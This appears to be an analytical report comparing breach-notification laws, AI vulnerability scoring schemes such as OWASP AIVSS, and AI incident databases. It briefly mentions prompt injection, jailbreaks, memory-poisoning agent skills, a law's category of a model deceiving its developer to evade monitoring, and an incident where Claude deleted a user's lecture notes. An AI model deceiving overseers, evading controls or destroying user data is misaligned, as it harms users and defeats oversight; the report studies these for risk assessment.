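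Tim Hickman, a partner at another law firm, White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make "very little difference for most companies", because first reports are necessarily vague and the details follow later.

The new threshold would matter much more when an organisation can't tell who saw the data. At present, such an organisation should notify because it can't easily show that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, it could decide not to notify, since it can't show that a high risk is likely. The Commission presents the change as a focus on higher-risk breaches, but it would also reverse the default for breaches of unknown risk.

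### Triggers written for AI

The EU AI Act has its own reporting duty, in Article 73, for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider must report a "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
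- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", meaning one that harms people's collective interests across several EU countries.

These duties have not started. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates for incident reports as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

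The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so a leak that broke the GDPR could count as a reportable infringement on a plain reading of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reads the Act more narrowly, so that providers would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that need no action. One of its examples involves privacy, a tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises people's insurance premiums, but the people in that example have already paid the higher premiums.

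A provider that doesn't know how many people a leak affected can't tell whether it was large in scale. It could file an incomplete first report, which the Act allows, but nothing in the narrow reading prompts it to. By contrast, the Commission says that a provider that can't yet tell whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible should send a first report within the two-day deadline. A similar instruction for leaks of unknown scope would largely solve this problem. The Commission has postponed guidance on how Article 73 will fit with the GDPR's breach notices.

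Copilot's email summaries would probably fall outside Article 73, because a general office assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But that duty concerns the model, and Microsoft traced the Copilot fault to a code error.

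California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, uses a narrower trigger. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which can occur before anyone is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

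Under SB 53, an event can therefore count as serious before it does damage, but only if it is of a kind that has little to do with personal data. Exposing a million medical records would not meet the definition unless the assistant also deceived its developer and raised the risk of catastrophe. California's ordinary breach law is more relevant. TechGDPR's *Digital omnibus* reports that since January 2026 businesses have had 30 days from discovering an incident involving personal information to notify residents.

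| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | If nobody can tell who saw the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Impermissible use or disclosure of unsecured health data | 60 days from discovery | Notify |
| GDPR now | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Usually notify |
| GDPR as proposed | Breach likely to result in high risk | 96 hours from awareness | Often no notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident in a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | Probably no report |
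| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No report |

Every deadline in these rules runs from the moment somebody discovers the leak, so an undetected leak goes unreported. After discovery, HIPAA is the most likely to lead to a report and SB 53 the least.

### Presumed harm or proven harm

Some rules have an organisation report a leak unless it can show that the leak was harmless, while others have it report only if it can show that the leak did harm. Suppose, for example, that 100 leaks come to light and strangers read the data in 10 of them.

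| Default | No logs | Complete logs |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed harm | 100 reports, 90 of them unnecessary | 10 reports |
| Proven harm | No reports, 10 harmful leaks missed | 10 reports |

Suppose an organisation has 100 leaks, and complete logs would show that 10 caused harm. With those logs, it reports the same 10 whether the rule presumes harm or requires proof of it. Without them, it reports all 100 if harm is presumed and none if proof is required. Presuming harm therefore gives the organisation a reason to keep logs, whereas requiring proof gives it a reason to keep none if it cares only about avoiding reports.

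Over-reporting sends patients alarming letters about data that nobody read, and officials may miss the serious reports among the rest. HIPAA's rules make this worse by letting an organisation notify without a risk assessment, because skipping the assessment can be quicker. Organisations can report smaller breaches to HHS annually, which limits the load on HHS but not the number of letters to patients. An organisation that can't count its affected patients also can't be sure that it qualifies for annual reporting.

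Presuming harm encourages an organisation to record who read the data. Less obviously, it also gives the organisation a reason not to look for faults, because each discovery becomes more burdensome. The HIPAA regulation partly deals with this by treating a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. It is far from settled how much diligence is reasonable for an AI assistant that can fail without triggering an alert.

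The AI Act protects evidence more directly. A provider must inform the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates to the faulty component and edits to log files as such changes. This could slow the response to a leak. Few customers would have wanted Microsoft to delay its Copilot patch to notify a regulator. A provider could send a short notice first, or copy the logs and the faulty code before it patches.

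Sidhu and colleagues point out that recording user data for monitoring raises privacy concerns. A log of Copilot's prompts and answers is a second collection of the material that the customer labelled confidential, and a leak from it could be worse than the fault it helps to investigate.

With a hosted assistant, the hospital has to rebut the presumption that a breach occurred, but the vendor may be the only one who knows how far the fault spread. HIPAA requires a contractor that has a breach to notify the hospital within 60 days and, as far as possible, to identify each person affected. If Microsoft were the contractor, it would have to tell each hospital how far the fault spread, which it has not said publicly. Without such a duty, the customer reports too much because it can't check, and the vendor gains nothing from keeping better records.

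## What do scoring systems built for AI add to CVSS?

Data-protection rules grade a leak mainly by what the data contain and who might have seen them. The scoring systems that security specialists have built for AI mostly grade how much an AI system can do by itself. Part of the argument for these systems is that CVSS can't distinguish between different attacks on an AI system.

### The evidence against CVSS

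Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested four scoring methods on 56 published attacks against language models. They took eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks (which get a model to break its safety rules), prompt injection, and model extraction (which copies a model by querying it). The methods were CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating, and SSVC. DREAD is an older scheme that rates factors such as damage and the number of affected users. OWASP Risk Rating, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, combines likelihood with impact. SSVC uses a decision tree.

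The scores varied little from one attack to another. Factors with a fixed set of values, like those in CVSS, were the worst at distinguishing between attacks, and more general factors were somewhat better.

The study's evidence is weaker than its headline suggests. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) produced the scores, and the researchers averaged them and reviewed the reasoning. Averaging shrinks the differences between attacks whenever the models disagree, so the method may account for some of the similarity in scores. The researchers also tested the models on nine catalogued flaws that people had already scored. The models matched the published CVSS values exactly on seven of the nine, but matched the SSVC values on only one. CVSS scores are widely available online, so the models may have remembered them. The 56 attacks had no earlier scores for the models to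 remember, and so no benchmark for how much their scores should differ. Many of these attacks arrive over a network and need no special access, so a scale that gives them similar scores may be working properly.

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to choose CVSS 4.0 metrics for a labelled set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless agent skills. Agent skills are add-ons that teach an AI agent a new task through written instructions, often with some code. Skills that exposed data averaged only 1.84 (Low), the lowest of the seven malicious categories. The highest average, 4.54, went to skills that plant false material in an agent's long-term memory.

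Hossain and colleagues say the scores are low because the danger lies in plain-language instructions, and CVSS has no metric for how easily a sentence can steer an agent. But CVSS does have a metric for leaks, and the Low version of the Copilot email fault scores 5.3. The 1.84 average is better evidence about automated scoring than about CVSS. It probably means that the judge model saw no impact at all in many of these skills, and the scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. On the project's public leaderboard, the average CVSS score was 0.52 with one model and 3.35 with another, although the two did not necessarily score the same skills.

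### How AIVSS works

OWASP has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, came out on 19 March 2026, as Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

An agent's abilities can amplify the damage from a software flaw. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker slips database commands into an input field. In a passive reporting tool, this exposes the database. The same flaw does more damage in an agent that can read the results, understand them and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore takes the CVSS 4.0 Base score and adds points for what the agent can do. The grader rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1.

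| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly limited | Broad, powerful access |
| Language | Structured inputs only | For search and questions | Prompts drive tools and plans |
| Context | None | Narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive decisions |
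| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switches | Takes on roles or crosses customer boundaries |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex networks of agents |
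| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The sum of the ten ratings, from 0 to 10, feeds the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the number of points to add:

AARS = (10 − base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + AARS) × mitigation factor

The first line moves the base score some fraction of the way towards 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default), and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP's reason for this default is that many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so a demonstration differs little from a real attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences (the default), 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The severity bands are those of CVSS, with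 High starting at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

In the first worked example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to a public-facing agent that can generate code, and the agent infects the company's internal systems. The base score is 9.4. Persistence and Self-modification get 0.5 and the other eight factors get 1, for a sum of 9.0. AARS is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, and the final score is 9.9.

That example assumes weak defences. With strong ones the result is 9.92 × 0.67, or 6.6 (Medium), well below the base score of 9.4, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". Since 10 × 0.67 is 6.7, no flaw with strong defences can score above Medium, and any with a base score above 6.7 ends up below its base. There is some reason to lower a score for good defences, because the Base score ignores them, but this reduction is large and its size is a guess. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and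 wants to recalibrate it when users report how well their defences work.

OWASP presented the previous version, 0.5, as a draft that would become version 1.0, but then rewrote the formula for version 0.8. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) gives the old formula and uses it to grade threats to Google's protocol for AI shopping agents that make payments. That formula averaged the base score and the factor sum, then applied the two multipliers. Averaging often lowered scores. For example, one threat with a base score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5 scored 7.2. The version 0.8 formula gives 9.4 for the same two numbers, which moves the threat from the bottom of High into Critical, though the list of factors has also changed slightly.

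### Grading the Copilot email fault

AIVSS is meant for agents, and Copilot Chat is only partly an agent. In this illustration, Copilot read and summarised emails without acting on them, so Autonomy, Tools, Multi-agent and Self-modification get 0. Language, Non-determinism, Opacity and Persistence get 0.5 each. Context gets 1 because Copilot draws on emails, documents and chats, and Identity gets 1 because it works with the permissions of whoever is asking. The scores add up to 4.0.

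The threat multiplier is hard to apply to a fault without an attacker. A grader could choose 0.50 because nobody has exploited anything, or 1.00 because the failure happened in real use. The table gives all three values, with no discount for mitigation.

| Confidentiality | CVSS 4.0 base | Multiplier 0.50 | Multiplier 0.97 (default) | Multiplier 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.0 (Low) | 3.9 (Low) | 4.0 (Medium) |
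| Low | 5.3 | 6.2 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) | 7.2 (High) |
| High | 7.1 | 7.7 (High) | 8.2 (High) | 8.3 (High) |

AIVSS narrows the range of possible scores, which was 0.0 to 7.1 in CVSS 4.0. It doesn't determine whether anyone learned something they shouldn't have, which is what separates the rows. With the default multiplier, version 0.5 would have given scores of 1.9, 4.5 and 5.4, so the worst case is Medium in that version of AIVSS and High in the next.

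The middle row's severity rating also depends on how the grader scores Non-determinism. The failure came from a code error that let the wrong folders through, and a strict grader might say that the model's variability had nothing to do with it. Aviv and colleagues adopted a similar rule for their own grading, counting Non-determinism only where a language model's decision helps the attack succeed. Setting that factor to 0 lowers the sum to 3.5 and the default score from 7.1 (High) to 6.9 (Medium).

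The mitigation factor understates severity when a control fails silently. A customer that tested its data loss prevention rule in December 2025 and found that it worked could fairly have claimed strong mitigation. In late January the rule was no longer protecting Sent Items and Drafts. Unaware of this, the customer would still have multiplied by 0.67, scoring the worst case at 5.5 instead of 8.2. Customers who trust a control most therefore get the largest discount, even while the control is broken.

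### What the ten factors leave out

None of the ten factors rates how sensitive the data are or how many people they describe, so a marketing agent and a hospital assistant with the same abilities get the same factor sum. Only the Confidentiality metric in the base score can reflect the difference in their data.

In one of the worked examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal company data. OWASP rates Confidentiality Low because the leak is incidental to the tampering. The base score is 5.8, the factor sum is 7.5, and the final score is 8.9 (High). A grader could raise Confidentiality to High if the leaked material were serious enough, but has nowhere to record how many people it concerned. This omission is strange because the older OWASP Risk Rating includes the number of people whose personal data a flaw could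 disclose, on a scale from one individual to millions.

The agent-skill benchmark shows that a score for agents can include both. Hossain and colleagues rate each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: how easily text can hijack it (IFR), how sensitive its data are (DG), whether its actions can be undone (AI), how far harm spreads (BR), and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills (CA). They combine the ratings as follows:

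Score = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

Their example is a skill that searches a mailbox and deletes whatever the user describes. Its ratings are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which give a score of 7.2 (High). If the mailbox held health records, the sensitivity rating would rise from 2 to 3 and the score to 7.8. If the harm reached every user of the platform instead of one small group, the score would rise by another 0.7. These increases are modest, and "every user of the platform" covers a service with fifty customers as well as one with fifty million. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are a design choice. Still, someone who reads the five ratings can see whether the score reflects sensitive data, wide reach or neither.

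The AIVSS factor that comes closest to measuring silence is Opacity, which rates whether anyone can trace what the agent did. Opacity is one of ten factors, so it can close at most a tenth of the gap between the base score and 10. For the Copilot fault, it can add at most 0.47 points to a base score of 5.3, or 0.29 to a base score of 7.1. The limit applies even when missing records are the whole problem. In one worked example, a defect leaves logs missing or wrong across several agents, so nobody can reconstruct an incident. The score rises from 5.3 to 8.3, but Opacity accounts for only 0.46 of those three points, and most of the rest comes from factors such as Autonomy and Tools. The score rates the logging defect itself, so it would not change if the defect hid a leak for a year.

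At the other end, the formula has no exception for a base score of 0, so an agent with a factor sum of 9.0 gets 8.7 (High) for a flaw that does no damage by CVSS's rules. The Copilot fault in the "None" row gets its 3.9 the same way. A failed control may deserve more than 0.0, but a spelling mistake in a Copilot menu would also score 3.9 under this formula, because the score depends only on the agent when the base is 0.

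### Is amplification a sound idea?

An attacker can do more with an agent that sends messages and moves files than with a search box, and a Base score written for the underlying software flaw may not reflect that. The breakdown into factors also helps whoever has to fix the problem. In the last worked example, an attacker slowly shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1, which would put the problem near the bottom of the queue under CVSS alone. The final score is 7.1, so most of it comes from the agent's abilities. In such cases OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by cutting its memory or requiring human approval, before working on a patch.

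The objections are mostly about the formula. One is double counting. CVSS 4.0 already rates damage to subsequent systems, and OWASP tells graders to include every system the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. In the code-generation example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the base score through those ratings, then also gets the maximum score for Tools, Identity and Multi-agent.

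The ten factors are also weighted equally, with no stated reason. The power to act unsupervised in a critical system adds as much as a plain-language interface, which nearly every modern assistant has. Some factors tend to occur together. Most assistants built on a language model will score above zero for Language, Non-determinism and Opacity, so a good part of the factor sum reflects only that the system uses a language model.

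One might at least expect the extra points to separate serious flaws from minor ones. In the ten worked examples they do the opposite.

| | CVSS 4.0 base | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | 2.1 and 9.4 | 7.1 and 10.0 |
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

The specification warns that amplification can significantly reorder findings, but in these examples the order barely changes. The only reversal is between cascading failures between agents, which rise from 7.1 to 9.4, and identity impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. A compromised code library (9.3) and an access-control violation (8.7) both end up at 9.7. OWASP picked these ten as serious risks in capable agents, so the scores for a more ordinary set of flaws would presumably be more spread out. But for an organisation with many capable agents, AIVSS may put most findings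 in the top two bands, which is the complaint Mansour Bahar and Wazan made about CVSS.

It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. The rubric bases scores on what the agent can do, but the examples often base them on what matters in the scenario. A compromised code library gets 0 for Language because the attack involves no language, regardless of what the agent built on that library can do. In the public-relations example, the agent gets full marks for Self-modification because it retrieves material from a poisoned database, although the rubric reserves that mark for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. If the people who wrote the rubric apply it this loosely, other graders' scores will probably differ as well.

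OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so users should not average them and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. Yet the formula subtracts an ordinal base score from 10, multiplies the gap by a sum of ordinal ratings and adds the result to the base score. CERT/CC's researchers criticised CVSS for multiplying the weights of ordered labels, and AIVSS adds a second layer of such arithmetic to the CVSS score.

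### Has anyone tested AIVSS?

No published study seems to have checked version 0.8 against real incidents, or against an independent panel's view of which flaws are worst. The one test of agreement between raters used version 0.5. Aviv and colleagues asked eight people from universities and industry to rate threats to the payment protocol. Each person rated 15 of 25 threats by choosing values for the CVSS metrics and the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the scores and severity bands. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the band given by the researchers' own rater.

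This is far better agreement than hospital staff reach with harm indices, but the comparison favors AIVSS. The old averaging formula compressed the scores, and only 8 of the 48 threats in the full catalogue reached High in any version of the payment system, so some of the agreement may be due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters had also worked through two practice examples first, and the researchers had tightened some of the rules. The result suggests that trained people can apply the scheme consistently to one well-described system. It can't show that the bands are right, and it is weak evidence about version 0.8, in which a half-point difference on one factor can move a score into another band.

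### Grading by data, or by the route to it

Microsoft's security team grades reported vulnerabilities in AI systems as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, without using a formula. For prompt injection, the grade depends on whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that steals another user's data is Critical if it works without a click and Important if it needs one. For attacks that draw information out of the model itself, the grade mostly depends on how the company has classified that information.

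| What the attacker can do | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct records from the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Learn whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Recover another user's inputs | Important | Low | Low |
| Copy the model | Critical | Important | Low |

Unlike AIVSS, this table grades the same attack differently for confidential and public material. Some of its priorities are debatable. Copying a confidential model is Critical, but recovering another user's confidential inputs is only Important, which ranks the owner's property above the customer's secrets. No row mentions the number of people affected. The inference rows apply only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result, so a technique that yields plausible but unreliable fragments of someone's medical notes might get no grade.

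Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, keep CVSS but apply it to whole attack paths. They accept the finding that CVSS barely separates individual attacks on language models, but argue that it does better once an analyst links the attacks into sequences. They model a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can read health records. For each goal an attacker might have, they draw a tree of the steps that lead to it, and give each step the CVSS 3.1 exploitability value of a similar known flaw.

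The analyst then combines the values, using the easiest option where an attacker has a choice and the hardest step where an attack needs several. To inject a malicious prompt, for example, an attacker might hijack a clinician's account (2.84), infect a clinician's computer (3.89) or intercept the connection (2.22). Infecting the computer is easiest, so that stage gets 3.89. The injection itself also gets 3.89, so the whole path does too. The analyst adds the impact once, at the end. A High impact on one property adds 3.60, which brings the total to 7.5.

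Nagaraja and Bahsi's method helps a hospital decide where to put its defences. Making clinicians' accounts harder to hijack, for example, doesn't change the path's score, because infecting a computer is still easier. But the method adds nothing to CVSS as a measure of how bad a leak is. It gives every path that ends in a leak of health records the same impact of 3.60, so the scores differ only by how easy the attack is. An attack that reveals whether one patient's data went into the training set has the same impact as one that extracts the full records. Nagaraja and Bahsi also leave out logging and alerts, reasoning correctly that these don't make an attack harder. A hospital that would notice a leak within the hour therefore gets the same score as one that would never find out.

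### Should harmful content have its own scale?

Some failures of AI systems involve no theft or broken access control. For example, a user might talk a chatbot into producing abuse or dangerous instructions. If a prompt injection only lets the attacker influence what the model writes, Microsoft classifies it as a "content-related issue" and gives it no security grade. The company assesses such issues separately, under its responsible AI principles.

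A good argument for the split is that CVSS measures effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a hateful answer may affect none of them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan similarly note that jailbreaks change how a model behaves without necessarily causing a breach or an outage. The harm depends on what the text says, who reads it and what they do next, and security analysts have no particular skill at judging that. Putting both kinds of failure on one scale would also require someone to decide how many abusive answers are as severe as one stolen database.

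AIVSS scores inaccurate answers on the same scale as an attacker taking over a server. The assistant that is manipulated into drifting toward inaccurate answers gets 7.1 (High). Microsoft's classification would treat the same manipulation as a content-related issue unless it also exposed someone's data or let the attacker act as another user. A company that used both systems would therefore rate the problem High under AIVSS and give it no security grade under Microsoft's classification.

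The boundary between the two is less clear for agents, because an agent's text can be an instruction to another program. Misleading output that a person would ignore may trigger a payment or delete a file. Microsoft's classification handles this reasonably well because it bases severity on the result. An injection that leads to privileged actions for another user is rated Critical or Important.

Privacy failures fit the split least well. An assistant asked why a colleague has been away might find her diagnosis in a badly protected file and tell the whole team. A security analyst may see no flaw in the assistant, because everyone on the team had permission to open the file. A content reviewer who looks for abuse or dangerous instructions may see an accurate, polite answer. The harm comes from giving true information to people who would never have looked for it.

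The classification for AI also has no row for the Copilot email fault, in which a confidentiality control failed. The rows on prompt injection and extraction do not apply because there was no attacker, and the summaries were not harmful as text. But a broken confidentiality rule is clearly a security matter to the customer who wrote it.

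## What do AI incident databases show about severity?

One way to test a severity scale would be to apply it to many real failures with known consequences. Public databases hold thousands of AI incidents, but most of these databases don't record severity. The one that rates every case uses a language model to assign the ratings, mostly from news reports, which often omit how many people a failure affected.

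### How cases get in

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on volunteers to submit articles about incidents, usually from the news. A human editor decides whether each submission belongs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so an entry doesn't prove that anybody was hurt.

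The OECD's monitor automatically groups news articles that cover the same event, then uses language models to classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. It looks for related articles only within a rolling four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit months after an incident can create a new entry. It also sometimes includes articles about general trends.

A third database, AIAAIC, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its scope is wide enough to include an entry about smog caused by the gas turbines at an xAI data centre rather than by an AI system (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*).

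The MIT AI Incident Tracker collects no cases of its own. It takes AIID's reports and adds ratings.

| Database | Size | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Newest entry is number 1618 (July 2026) | Only in an older, optional set of labels |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | None shown |
| AIAAIC | 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" (September 2024) | None |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents, all from AIID | Five levels, rated by a language model |

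The AIID figure comes from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the OECD figure from OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and the MIT figure from MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

The OECD total is more than ten times AIID's, but much of the difference comes from hazards, duplicates and stories in which nothing happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor as they stood in September 2026, removed OECD reports that involved no actual harm, and merged records of the same event. That left 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 were in AIID or AIAAIC and 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor.

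### Kinds of harm

The best-known labels for AI harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Sidhu and colleagues explain that CSET separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Annotators then choose a category, such as physical health, financial loss or a violation of human rights.

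If a leaked payslip helps a fraudster empty someone's bank account, the loss is tangible and has occurred. No one has reported an observable loss from the Copilot email fault, so any harm was intangible, and annotators could disagree about whether it occurred. They could also record a potential harm if a summary might still reach a journalist. None of these labels expresses degree, so a leak of one diagnosis gets the same labels as a leak of 100,000. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity and the spread of harm to future versions.

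*CSETv0*, an older set of CSET labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID), has a field called "Overall severity of harm", and two annotators classified each incident independently. But Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of AIID's sets of labels to the whole database. Agarwal and Nene found no severity field among the standard fields of AIID or AIAAIC, and AIAAIC showed its harm data only to paying members.

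Perset and Aranda proposed a ladder of terms for the OECD, in which an incident can become a "serious incident" or a "disaster", and a hazard can become a "serious hazard". Entries in the OECD's public monitor use only the two basic terms. In November 2026 the OECD monitor classified both of these events as AI incidents with economic or property harm:

- Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered;
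- Qantas planned to cut 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted more AI.

### The MIT ratings

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker rates severity. A language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, summarises all the reports on an incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to misclassifications.

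The scale had ten categories: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13, with the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. Each category has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The company Arcola AI runs the model.

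In the ten-category version, each category gets three ratings. The direct rating covers harm that the reports tie to the incident itself, the indirect rating covers knock-on harm, and the inferred rating covers harm that the model deduces from the reports. If an assistant told a team about a colleague's diagnosis, the disclosure would be direct harm, the colleague losing their job later would be indirect, and distress not mentioned in the reports would be inferred.

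Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Errors were more common in categories that depend on interpretation than in numerical ones. Most ratings are 1, which makes an 80% match easier to reach. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents got a 1, so a tool that rated everything 1 would match those ratings 78% of the time.

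The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and has an article on this forthcoming. Elsewhere on its site, it still describes a systematic validation as unfinished. Agreement between two experts may not be a demanding standard either, given how often clinicians disagreed about harm to patients.

The rating for one early case shows how hard the levels are to interpret. In December 2018, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, which sent 24 workers to hospital, one of them in critical condition. In the MIT data, what appears to be the same case is rated 2 for direct physical harm, one step above negligible.

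### What 1,498 rated incidents show about privacy

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the MIT ratings as of June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents with 30 ratings each. Only 112 of the incidents had privacy and security as their main domain, but every incident had privacy ratings.

Each category has an AIH score, which rises as more incidents receive high ratings. Privacy ranked third of the ten categories for direct harm (0.311) and fourth for both indirect (0.285) and inferred harm (0.351).

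They chose AIH because it avoids treating the steps on the scale as equal in size. But the calculation they describe appears to reduce to (average rating + 0.5) / 6, which treats them as equal. By that formula, a category in which every incident was rated 1 would score exactly 0.25, and environmental harm scores 0.2499. The published scores can therefore be converted back to average ratings.

| Category | Direct | Indirect | Inferred |
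|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 1.29 | 1.65 |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The privacy average of 1.37 mixes how often privacy harm occurs with how bad it is, because the negligible level includes incidents with no reported privacy harm. The average would be about the same if one incident in eight were a 4 and the rest were 1s, or if 37% were 2s and the rest were 1s. The rows can't be strictly compared, because Mylius does not claim that a given level of privacy harm is equivalent to the same level of financial harm.

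The physical harm rating is nearly the same whether direct (1.14) or inferred (1.16), presumably because reporters usually find out whether anyone was injured. The privacy rating rises from 1.37 to 1.60, so the inferred rating includes harm that the reports don't describe. That may be reasonable, but part of that rating is the model's guess.

Giudici and colleagues also ranked the categories by how concentrated their ratings were across the three pathways. Environmental harm came first and privacy eighth. Environmental harm leads because almost no incident in the database involved it. It scores 0.461, and by their formula a category in which all 1,498 incidents had the same rating on every pathway would score 0.462. They warn that a high score does not mean greater severity, but they also suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention, which is hard to defend when a category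 can rank first because it has almost no incidents.

### Twelve entries, up to 110,025 harms

Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which people in the United States sought a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. To find out how often the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they had a language model search AIID for matching entries. The model found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. It found 12 for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

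Six of the 12 entries described individuals, three described safety tests, and three summarised broader patterns. Two of the broader summaries account for nearly all the harms counted. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that promote harms such as self-harm. Counting entries gives a sixfold rise from 2024 to 2025, while adding up the harms gives a rise of at least five-thousandfold.

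They then searched the OECD monitor and made their own estimate from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use.

| Source | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 77 |
| OECD monitor, harms after removing duplicates and trend stories | 4 |
| AIID, matching entries | 12 |
| AIID, harms those entries represent | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimate from usage data | About 4 million |

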